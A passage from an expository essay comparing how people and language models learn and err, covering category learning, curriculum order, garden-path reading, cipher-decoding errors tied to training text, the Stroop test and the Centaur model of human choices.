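| 3 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 11.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
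| 5 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 28.8% |
| 6 | 20.5% | 11.7% | 42.0% |

The network trained on weighted sums was nearly as bad at Type 2 as at Type 6. ERMI had the same design but did far better on Type 2, so the difference must come from the problems the two networks were trained on. This is good evidence that the problems a learner has seen before affect which new ones are hard for it.

ERMI's order of difficulty matches people's only for the easiest and hardest types, although Jagadish and colleagues claim that the whole order is the same. ERMI made slightly more errors on Type 2 than on Types 3 to 5, and its error rate only doubled from Type 1 to Type 6, while people's rose tenfold. The researchers had adjusted the randomness of ERMI's choices to bring its errors as close to people's as possible, so the overall level of error isn't a prediction.

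The shape of the curve was wrong too. According to Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, ERMI stopped improving after four blocks, whereas people kept learning until the end on most types. (This earlier paper gives lower average errors for people on Types 2 to 5, but in the same order.)

ERMI matched people better in some other experiments. People learn rising straight lines more easily than falling ones, and so did ERMI, probably because about 75% of the relationships Claude 2 generated to train it were straight lines, mostly rising. In another task, people start by comparing each item with a typical member of the category and later compare it with individual items they remember. ERMI's early answers didn't clearly fit either method, but it also shifted towards comparison with individual items.

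The researchers then gave the shapes to Claude 2 itself. They described each one in words, listed the earlier trials with the right answers, and asked for the next category. The prompt told Claude 2 to try its best rather than to act like a student. In more than 90 runs on each type, it didn't show the human pattern of difficulty. So a model could invent realistic problems without learning the way people do, even though its training text very likely included descriptions of Shepard's famous result. Claude 2 is old and the researchers used a single prompt, so newer models or other prompts may give different results. But the result counts against the idea that a model will automatically get human learning curves from reading what people write.

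Unlike Centaur, ERMI was trained only on numbers and categories, not on human choices, so its limited resemblance to people is harder to attribute to imitation. People may still have influenced it indirectly, because the prompts asking Claude 2 for training problems began "I am a psychologist", and Claude 2 may have generated the kind of problem that psychologists like.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

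In one experiment, when a simple rule separated two categories, people learned them better by seeing all of one category before the other (blocked examples) than by seeing a random mixture (interleaved examples), with an effect size of *d* = 0.47. Interleaved examples worked better when there was no simple rule (*d* = 0.33). The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.47 means that the average blocked learner did better than about 68% of the interleaved learners.

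Russin and colleagues tested whether one network could show both effects. They used 64 items that varied in two features, like lines of different length and angle. In the version with a simple rule, one feature decided the category. In the other version, they rotated the category boundary by 45 degrees so that both features mattered. They trained the network on 32 items, blocked or interleaved, and tested it on the rest.

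A transformer that could learn only by changing its weights did better with interleaved examples in both versions. After it learned category A and moved on to B, the new weight changes overwrote the old ones and its accuracy on A collapsed, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The researchers then trained a transformer on many sorting tasks until it could learn a new one in context. When they let it learn both in context and by changing its weights, it showed the human pattern. With a simple rule and blocked examples, it got nearly everything right straight away, so there were few errors to change its weights. With the rotated boundary, in-context learning failed and the errors changed the weights. This caused forgetting, which made interleaved examples work better than blocked ones.

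But in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, an earlier version of the same work, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) explain that blocking helped because they had deliberately made the training tasks blocked and rule-like. The experiment shows that one network can have both effects, but it doesn't explain why people do better with blocks.

Their test of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 is more interesting, because nobody had trained these language models to do better with blocked examples. The models had to learn where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with the colour giving one coordinate and the animal the other. A learner who had seen a blue elephant and a red alligator could therefore work out the place of a blue alligator. The models saw nine of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, and had to place the other 16. Like people,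 they did better when the row and the column came one after the other than when the researchers shuffled the examples. They did badly when the researchers rotated the grid.

Russin and colleagues suggest that the models share this human learning preference because they trained on text, which people usually write in an order that helps the reader. They couldn't test the other half of their theory on these models because changing the weights of large models was too expensive. Both models are also several generations old.

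The trade-off between the two kinds of learning may also affect how long a learner remembers something. According to Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), the harder a task was for the network, the more likely the network was to remember it later, and the same is true of people. Michael Frank, one of the researchers, explains that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, while less is stored there when someone learns a rule without errors.

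In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiments, people and transformers responded in nearly the same way to the overall mix of training examples, but only people benefited from a schedule that put varied examples early. A researcher who had varied only the mix would have concluded that people and transformers learned alike.

### Invented plurals and grammars

Invented languages are useful because neither people nor models can know the answers beforehand. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three invented-language experiments for GPT-4o and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers.

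In the first, learners met nine made-up nouns. Some formed the plural with *-ka*, and each of the others had its own ending. Learners then had to form the plurals of new nouns. One condition had five regular nouns and four exceptions, and the other had three regular nouns and six exceptions. The original experiment tested a proposal that children adopt a rule for *N* words only if there are at most *N*/ln *N* exceptions. For nine words the limit is about 4.1, so children should adopt the rule only in the first condition. The table gives the share of new plurals formed with *-ka*.

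| Learner | 5 regular, 4 exceptions | 3 regular, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

The children behaved as the proposal predicts. The adults used *-ka* roughly as often as they had heard it. Ma and Xu conclude that o3-mini resembles adults, because neither showed a significant difference between the conditions. That is plausible, but with only ten adults and 15 runs of the model in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Like the children, GPT-4o responded strongly to the number of regular nouns, but it used *-ka* much less than they did.

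The second experiment was about how words combine. Each sentence had two phrases, each with a marker word followed by a content word from that marker's group. People quickly learned that markers come first. They found it harder to learn which marker went with which group, though they improved over four rounds of testing, especially when the markers were very frequent.

Neither model improved over the rounds or did better when the markers were more frequent. o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, and in many runs its written explanation was that it had treated anything different from the examples as wrong. GPT-4o rejected all the ungrammatical sentences and accepted about 60% of the grammatical ones, so it made slightly fewer errors than people.

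In the third experiment, learners judged whether strings of letters such as "X X V J" followed a hidden grammar or broke it by one letter, and were told after each answer if they were right. Here both models improved from block to block, as people had, and the simpler grammar was easier for both. The models saw only 120 strings and the people saw 480, so we can't compare how fast they learned.

Ma and Xu conclude that the resemblance depends on the part of language and is closest in syntax. But the letter-string experiment was the only one that gave feedback on every answer, and also the only one in which the models' accuracy rose over time. Repeating the second experiment with feedback would help show whether the kind of grammar or the feedback made the difference.

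### People reorganise what they learn

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, which Han and McClelland presented at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, compared people with models and included both kinds of learning in models. The learners had to work out how five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley, supposedly ranked at chess. In training, they judged sentences such as "X is better than Y" only about neighbours in the ranking, and each pair of names always came in the same order. The test then covered all the pairs in both orders. Someone who has learned that Lincoln beats Einstein and Einstein beats Kennedy should be able to tell that Kennedy is worse than Lincoln.

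The models' learning curves were very different from people's. People needed ten repetitions on average to score above 90% on the studied sentences. Three language models with 67 to 70 billion weights needed two when the sentences stayed in their context, but 35 when they had to learn by changing their weights. The figure of 35 depends partly on settings the researchers chose, such as how much each error changes the weights. When the models learned by changing their weights, they also improved very little at first, unlike people.

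After training, these models got every studied sentence right, which was better than people did, but they were worse at inferring what followed from those sentences. On the test they averaged 78.5% when Einstein ranked above Presley and 72.8% when he ranked below, compared with 90.4% and 85.8% for people. When the names came in the opposite order, the models scored at chance. The human averages are somewhat inflated, because Han and McClelland left out the 18 of their 72 participants who hadn't learned the sentences well enough.

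Of the 54 remaining participants, 37 said they had a single ranked list clearly in mind during the test, although nobody had told them to turn the sentences into one. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. In-context learning brought the models closer to people. But even when the models could write out their reasoning first, they still had trouble with some of the indirect comparisons, particularly when Presley ranked above Einstein.

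Han and McClelland then gave one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, the finished ranking instead of the sentences, and it answered almost perfectly. When they gave it only the sentences needed for each question, it did about as well as the people who hadn't made a list. The model could reason from the ranking but, unlike the more successful participants, had not made one for itself. This difference may not last, because these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model that reasons at length might well start by writing down the list.

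### The same average from different learners

Most of these comparisons use average learning curves, and an average can have a shape that no individual learner has. Suppose ten people are learning a rule with two possible answers. Each guesses, and so scores 50%, until the rule suddenly becomes clear, and from then on scores 100%. One person gets it in the first block, another in the second, and so on until the tenth. After *b* blocks, the average score is

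(*b* × 100% + (10 − *b*) × 50%) / 10 = 50% + 5*b*%.

The average climbs smoothly by five points a block, from 55% to 100%, though nobody learned gradually. Ten people who each improved by five points a block would produce the same line. If a model's average matched that line, we couldn't tell whether the model learned suddenly or gradually, let alone whether it learned by the same process as people.

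Researchers can distinguish sudden from gradual learning by looking at individual scores. In block 5, half of the sudden learners are at 100% and half are guessing, while all the gradual learners are at about 75%. With 16 trials per block, the standard deviation between learners would be about 27 points for sudden learners and 11 for gradual learners. Researchers can also align the records at each learner's last error. Before that error, a sudden learner's accuracy is flat, while a gradual learner's is already rising.

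In real data, an average can hide differences between learners. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained 30 transformers on each mix of pictures. At one mix, between the equal one and the heavily repetitive ones, about half of the networks solved the task and the other half stayed at chance. Their average would be around 55%, which describes none of them. In Ma and Xu's plural experiment, adults used *-ka* 65% of the time on average, but some always used it and others rarely or never did. The runs of o3-mini were split in a similar way, which is better evidence that the model resembles people than the averages are.

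Averaging could also hide sudden learning in Shepard's task. People who try out one feature at a time on a Type 1 problem might well go straight from guessing to making no errors, and the average error rate would still fall smoothly. ERMI's curve is the average of 50 runs of one network, so even a perfect match on all six types would not show whether any person learned as the network did. Repeated runs of a model are also a poor substitute for a group of people, because the runs all start from the same weights, while people bring different histories to the experiment.

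A mismatch between average learning curves is more informative than a match. If people and models learned by the same process, at the same speed and from the same starting point, their averages would agree. When the averages differ, the process, speed or starting point must differ, though it may be only the speed.

### How much language, and in what order?

Children learn to talk from far less language than models train on. Michael C. Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start to produce sentences after hearing around 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). He compared this with GPT-2, a model from 2019: "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator".

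Current models train on far more words than toddlers hear. OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data, trained on a mixture of about six trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is 4.5 trillion words, or 150,000 times the upper figure for toddlers. A person who heard ten million words a year would need 450,000 years to hear that many.

The ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a model trained on trillions of words can also write software and summarise case law, which a toddler can't do. Frank's comparison with GPT-2 is fairer, since it holds the number of words fixed. But a count of words leaves out most of what a child receives. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, Caroline Rowland points out that children handle objects, crawl towards new toys and point at whatever interests them, and adapt their learning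 as they go. A child who hears "cup" while reaching for one gets information that the word alone doesn't carry. So we can't tell from the number of words how much of the child's advantage comes from a better way of learning and how much from better information.

We have less evidence about the order in which children and models learn things, but we should expect some differences just from how training works. At the start, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token about the same probability, so the penalty for each is about ln 50,000, or 10.8. Once the model has learned that "the" makes up about one word in twenty, the penalty for each "the" drops to 3.0. A model can therefore reduce its penalty a great deal early on by learning which words are common, whereas children's first words are usually for people and things around them.

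Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, looked at a later stage, when a model learns facts about whole categories. Children learn that aeroplanes are fast, that red ones are just as fast, and that broken ones aren't. The researchers tested 12 models on 199 such facts. For 81.9% of the facts, the smallest model, with 14 million weights, gave the property a higher probability when the prompt included a supporting detail, such as a strong engine for "fast", than when it didn't. The largest models did this only about half the time, no better than chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that large models memorise the plain statement so well that the helpful context adds nothing. If that's right, small and large models are not like younger and older children, because children don't normally lose this sensitivity to context as they learn more.

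Mun and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on simple stories about invented groups, such as the "pezzdens", who are fast. When the stories only repeated that pezzdens are fast, the model became less flexible in using the fact. It did better with a mixture of plain statements, individual examples, exceptions and explanations. Children hear about the world in a similarly mixed way, but the study tested no children, so we can't say whether repetition would affect them the same way.

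### Should pretraining count as evolution?

A defender of models can reply that the comparison with toddlers is unfair because it counts only what children learn after birth. A new model starts with random weights, but a newborn's brain is not random. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that people are intelligent at simple things from the start and build on that, whereas AI can "start very dumb and become very smart". If evolution gave children this head start, models may need some of those trillions of words to make up for it, and pretraining would correspond to evolution and childhood together.

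The reply that pretraining stands in for evolution as well as childhood learning is partly right. Meta-learning supports it, because slow training over many tasks can produce a network that learns new tasks quickly, much as evolution produced animals that learn quickly. The reply also removes one objection to models, since there is no reason for pretraining to follow the order of a child's development if it is also making up for evolution.

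But evolution can't have given children most of what pretraining gives a model. No child is born knowing English, the rules of chess or the plot of *Hamlet*. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Whatever evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, so it must consist largely of ways of learning rather than facts.

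If pretraining stands in for evolution, as the reply holds, we should judge a model's ability to learn by what it does after pretraining. Han and McClelland's experiment is a small test of this, because their models and participants both already knew who Einstein and Presley were. The models learned the sentences faster than people when given them in context, but would lose them once the text was gone. They could have kept what they learned when it was trained into their weights, but this took more than three times as many repetitions as people needed, and they could not reliably reverse the sentences.

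## Do models get confused where people do?

Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so we can often find out more about how a learner works from its mistakes than from its successes. People tend to go wrong when something misleads them or gives them too much to keep in mind. A system trained to predict text may also go wrong when the right answer, or the task itself, is rare in text.

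These two kinds of difficulty often coincide. For example, writers avoid sentences that readers find hard, which makes such sentences rare. The most useful cases are therefore those that involve only one of them. Counting 29 words is no harder for a person than counting 30, but the number 30 appears in text much more often.

Confusion in a model can show up as a wrong answer, a right answer given with less confidence, or the words "I'm confused". Researchers have mostly studied errors and probabilities.

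### Sentences that mislead their readers

"The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" is a garden-path sentence. Most readers first take it to mean that the hiker came across a dog, and have to revise that reading when they reach "was". Adding one word ("The hiker found *that* the dog was…") removes the ambiguity. So if people have more trouble with "was" in the first version, the ambiguity is the cause.

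Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, explains this trouble purely by how predictable each word is. A word's surprisal is the pretraining penalty measured in bits, −log₂ *p*, so a word with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The theory holds that each extra bit adds the same reading time in any sentence. The rival view is that readers build a structure for the sentence as they go, and lose extra time when it turns out to be wrong and they have to repair it.

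In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read garden-path sentences and matched versions without the ambiguity. They calculated surprisal in 409 ways, using language models of several designs. For each one, they estimated from ordinary sentences how reading changes with each additional bit of surprisal, then used that estimate to predict how people would read the garden-path sentences. The table gives the extra difficulty in the ambiguous versions.

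| Measure | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the key word, if the reader then moves on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Looking back from the key word | 92% more often | 8% more often |
| Looking back from the next word | 102% more often | 21% more often |
| Time to get past the next word, if the reader looks back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers kept going, surprisal predicted most of the slowdown, except in one type of sentence, where readers slowed by 33 ms on the next word and the prediction was 11 ms. The agreement is less exact than it looks, because the 95% interval for the human figure of 17 ms runs from 6 to 27 ms. But the models' failure to predict looking back is much too large for imprecise measurement to explain. So the pauses seem to depend on how improbable the words are, while the rereading seems to have some other cause. The researchers suggest that readers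 look back when they can't fit the word into the structure they have built.

The researchers tested whether surprisal could still explain the rereading if very improbable words took disproportionately more time to read. They compared words to which GPT-2 gave the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. Readers who looked back took an average of 802 ms to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. A rule based on surprisal alone can't give both figures. Better prediction doesn't help either, since larger models with more training predicted smaller garden-path effects. To reach even the low end of the estimate for the 584 ms slowdown, the two versions would have to differ in surprisal by about 34 bits. But the highest surprisal of any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits, according to the model that gave the most favourable conversion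 from bits to time.

Models' ability to keep more readings of a sentence open than people can does not seem to fully explain why they are less surprised. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tested this explanation with models that predict a sentence's structure as well as its words. The researchers could limit these models to considering anything from 1,000 structures down to one. With fewer structures, the predicted effects grew but remained far below the human ones, even after the researchers deleted every structure that fitted the correct reading. *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (Paape, Linzen and Vasishth, 2026) also concludes that surprisal from language models is not enough. Tal Linzen is an author of all three papers, so they are not entirely independent.

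Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) challenged this conclusion in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They trained GPT-2 further on people's reading times for garden-path sentences, taken from *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024), in which participants pressed a key to reveal each word. They then tested the smallest GPT-2 on new sentences with different verbs. Before the extra training, it predicted 7–19% of the human slowdown on the word after the key word, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards, it predicted 73–83%. It also predicted reading times for ordinary passages better, but predicted the text itself less well, by about 0.6 bits per token on one set of stories.

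So some word probabilities do reproduce most of the slowdown. But GPT-2 learned them from measurements of human readers, after failing to learn them from text. The match is therefore weak evidence that it processes sentences as people do. Yoshida and colleagues ask whether a theory that permits this kind of adjustment could ever fail a test. The adjustment does have some limits, since the same training reproduced at most 22% of a different reading difficulty, which psychologists usually attribute to memory. The key-press method also doesn't let people look back, so the new probabilities may not predict rereading.

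All these studies use a model's probabilities to predict what *people* do, and none shows whether the model itself ends up with the wrong reading. GPT-2 may give "was" a low probability and still treat the dog as the companion. It also doesn't need to reread, because it can use every word in its context each time it computes a new one. The length of the reasoning that newer models write before they answer might be a closer counterpart to rereading, but none of the 409 estimates came from such a model.

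The mismatch matters when developers use one model as a simulated user to check another model's instructions. *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, a summary by the US National Science Foundation, which funded part of the work, gives the example of someone putting up a shelf who can't tell whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud. If the simulated user has no trouble with the instruction, the developers won't notice that it is unclear.

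### Errors that follow the text

We can also ask what ought to be hard for a system trained on text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues did this in 2024 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it. They tested GPT-4 and four other models of the time on 11 tasks, most of which a person could do by following a simple procedure.

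One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The size of the shift mattered even more. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other, whereas a person who can count back 13 letters can also count back 12.

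Each coded message has only one correct solution, so it may seem odd that probability matters at all. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. In one message, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that its decoding favours "chanted" by 9 to 1, but that "changed" is 50 times as likely in such a sentence. The combined odds are 50 to 9 in favour of the wrong word, a probability of about 85%. The second factor would make no difference if the decoding were perfect, but it alone determines the answer when the decoding is very poor. For example, GPT-4 decoded one message about a university professor, written with a shift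 of 10, as "To be or not to be".

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. In counting tasks, several models did best on multiples of ten. Three of the five models were reasonably good at calculating (9/5)*x* + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poor at (7/5)*x* + 31, which is no harder but has no particular use.

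McCoy and colleagues didn't test people, and they point out that people also do better on familiar tasks and find improbable sentences harder to read. Models and people may therefore differ only in degree. But it's hard to imagine an adult who can reliably count 30 words but not 29. These errors are good evidence for the influence of training text because they occur where people have no special difficulty, which is also why a test designed for people would probably have missed them.

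The accuracy figures are out of date, since current models are much stronger. When McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its steps, it decoded many more messages, though it still did better with common shifts and probable answers. A version that could run code did much better in informal trials. Many current models can both write out their steps and run code. Once a model gets nearly everything right, researchers can't see the pattern in its accuracy, even if some of it remains, so they need harder tasks or a different measure.

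### Implausible sentences and extra sums

People sometimes take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail, and they do this more often when they are busy with another task. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tried to put a similar load on language models by placing sums between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the =". The models then answered a yes-or-no question about who did what. In one condition they had to solve the sums first, in another they could ignore the sums, and in a third there were no sums.

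In four of the six sentence types, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made more errors on implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which still answered nearly every question correctly. The other four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, generally made about as many errors either way.

Emura and Sugawara also recruited 33 people, but used data from only the 14 who did well enough. These people were less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, by 2.5 percentage points without sums, 3.5 points with sums they could ignore, and 6.4 points with sums they had to solve. The direction matches the three OpenAI models' results, but the sample was too small for a statistical test.

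Emura and Sugawara conclude that human-like comprehension comes from having to divide limited resources. In people, the sums take up working memory, so they start to forget the words of the sentence. A model's context keeps the whole sentence, however many sums there are. Models are limited too, because they do a fixed amount of computation for each token and have to pick out the relevant words from a longer text. But losing track of a sentence among distractions is different from forgetting it, and we shouldn't assume that the two limits work alike just because both produce errors.

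Hardly anyone writes sentences with sums between the words, and this rarity could also explain the errors. If the strange format makes a model's reading of the sentence less reliable, then by McCoy and colleagues' reasoning the model should rely more on what is likely anyway, such as bartenders blending cocktails. This fits the four models that did badly even when they could ignore the sums. It doesn't fully explain the other three, which usually had more trouble only when they had to solve the sums. If solving sums does use up a shared resource, harder sums should cause more misreadings in a text of the same length. The experiment included numbers of one to thirty digits, but longer numbers also make the text longer and stranger.

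### Reading the word instead of naming the colour

In the Stroop test, people see a word such as BLUE printed in red and have to name the ink colour. They are slower and less accurate when the word and the colour don't match, because they read the word automatically. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes a *PNAS Nexus* study in which Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the test to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using images that contained between one and forty words.

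GPT-4o named the colours correctly 91% of the time with five mismatched words, but only 1% of the time with 20 or 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held up on longer lists than GPT-4o's, but fell to 10% with 40 words. When the models failed, they read out the words instead of naming the colours. They could identify the colours, because they were nearly perfect when strings of Xs replaced the words.

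Small slips alone can't explain this collapse. Even if one mistake made a whole list wrong, getting 91% of the five-word lists right would mean GPT-4o got each word right about 98% of the time. At that rate, it would have got about 69% of the 20-word lists and 47% of the 40-word lists right.

The models made mistakes where people do, when reading a word conflicts with naming its colour. But people who take the test on a printed card, often with dozens of words, usually slow down and make a few slips; they don't stop naming the colours and start reading the words.

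According to Dolan, Patel thinks that transformers lack executive control, the ability to hold on to a goal against a strong habit. He also says that with more training data they could probably handle longer lists. It is therefore plausible that the models struggle partly because long lists of mismatched colour words are rare in training. When models ran code, they tended to solve the task perfectly, but Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person who blurs their vision so as not to read the word. He is right if the aim is to measure how well a system suppresses a habit, but whether a model will get confused in use depends a great deal on whether it can avoid the conflict. Both models also date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

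### Nonsense that sounds fine

"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds like a normal sentence until we try to work out what it compares. Linguists call such sentences Escher sentences, after the artist who drew impossible staircases. *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans* (Cong and Rayz, 2025) compares people's responses to these sentences with those of several models. The table gives average acceptability ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The human figures are approximate and come from an earlier study.

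| Sentence | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did (sensible) | 6.5 | 5.55 |
| … than the Americans did (strong illusion) | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| … than the American did (weak illusion) | 4.5 | 5.10 |

The order is the same, but for GPT-4o-mini the difference between the strong illusion and the sensible sentence was only 0.05, which is much too small to count as a human-like reaction.

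Cong and Rayz also asked 24 people and GPT-4o-mini who made fewer sandwiches. After the strong illusion, people answered "the Americans" 91% of the time and the model did so 89% of the time. Both hardly ever chose "none of the above". Cong and Rayz take this as a sign that both settle for a quick, shallow interpretation. That may be true, but choosing the phrase that has just appeared in the sentence requires very little interpretation.

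Word probabilities from open models such as Llama 2 and Falcon showed a different pattern. At the word "did", surprisal was lowest in the strong illusion, lower even than in the sensible sentence. The nonsense is made up of word sequences that are likely in English, so next-word probabilities are little help in detecting it. People are also fooled at first, but their ratings show that they still find something wrong. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were closer to people's than these probabilities were, though we can't tell how much of the difference comes from comparing different models.

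### Less confidence in a right answer

Confusion doesn't always cause an error. People who have learned several facts about the same person or place take longer to recognise any one of them, even when they get it right. Psychologists call this the fan effect. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in six models, using the probability each model assigned to the answer instead of response time (*Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*).

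Roberts and colleagues gave each model a list of about half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on it. When Mistral and SOLAR, two open models, correctly answered that a bird was absent, they were less confident about typical birds than about unusual ones. The researchers compare this to searching a deck of cards, where we are more likely to overlook a common card than a strange one. The other four models showed no significant effect. For birds on the list, Mistral was more confident about typical ones, and SOLAR showed no clear pattern.

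This result fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation as well as it fits human memory. Typical birds are more likely to be on any list of birds, so a system that relies on such expectations should be less sure that the robin is missing. That could be why familiar birds caused the doubt here, even if models usually have trouble with what is rare. Roberts and colleagues also report fan effects in some models when the overlap between facts came from the prompt. That is closer to the original experiments on people and harder to explain by what is common in the training text.

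### When a model writes that it is confused

None of these experiments relied on a model's statement that it was confused. Such statements are the easiest sign of confusion to copy, because the training text is full of them and a model can produce the words whatever its probabilities are. Errors are harder to copy unless they are well known. Lowered confidence is harder still, because text contains hesitant wording but not the probabilities in the writer's head. A statement of confusion can also be missing when it would be useful, as when GPT-4 gave its line from *Hamlet* as the decoded message.

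A model's statement that it is confused would be informative if it appeared mostly with wrong answers. Suppose a model writes "I'm confused" with 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Seeing the statement would then multiply the odds that an answer is wrong by six. But this alone wouldn't show whether the statement depends on anything inside the model, because the model could have learned from text which questions people find confusing, and those may be the ones it gets wrong.

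Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by using tasks whose difficulty for people doesn't match their rarity in text. A model that only copies people's statements of confusion should say it is confused after garden-path sentences, which textbooks describe as confusing, even if it answers questions about them correctly. If its statements depend on its own state, they should also appear where only the model has trouble, such as with a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places, and be much rarer with a shift of 13. People have no reason to write that 12 is more confusing than 13. However, newer models may well have trained on McCoy and colleagues' paper, so researchers would need new examples.

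## Does matching people across many tasks show that a model works as they do?

A resemblance between a model and people seems harder to explain away when it holds across many tasks, because each extra task should eliminate some rival explanations. For example, a program that always repeats its last choice might look human in a gambling game, but it will fail a memory test. If one model matches people at gambling, remembering, planning and sorting, a supporter of the cognition account can argue that the simplest explanation is that the model works much as people do.

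In 1973 Allen Newell complained that psychology had plenty of isolated findings and little to connect them, and he proposed building unified theories of cognition that would explain results from many experiments. But matching people across many tasks is good evidence that a model works as they do only if no single shortcut works on all the tasks, and a model trained directly on people's choices may have learned such a shortcut.

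### Ten million choices

Centaur is the best-known attempt to match people across many tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They first collected Psych-101, a set of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In a gardening task, for example, the text describes each tree's leaves and branches, then records which key the participant pressed and how many points it earned.

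The researchers then trained Llama to predict the participants' choices. They kept its original weights fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones. The training penalty counted only errors in predicting the choices.

To score Centaur, they averaged the same penalty over all *n* choices in a test:

score = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the probability that Centaur gave to the person's actual choice on trial *t*. Lower scores are better. Guessing evenly between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task.

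| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the test on new participants, the researchers trained on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested on the rest. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because Centaur could adapt to each person using all of that person's earlier choices in its context, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

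The other tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. The planning task replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The gambling game had three options, while those in the training data had two or more than three. Centaur's lead in the gambling game is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised model was hardly better than giving each option an equal chance, which scores ln 3, or 1.10.

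The logic problems came from the Law School Admission Test, whose questions normally have five options. Giving each of the five an equal chance results in a score of 1.61. So unless some questions had more than five options, Centaur's predictions were no better than guessing, although they were better than Llama's.

### How much does the task matter?

People in these experiments often repeat themselves. Suppose that a participant in a two-option game presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A program that knows this, and nothing at all about the game, scores

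−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50.

The 80% is invented, but the result is already better than the specialised models' average of 0.56.

Xie and Zhu conclude in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind. Centaur outperformed specialised models even when the text contained no task. In other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

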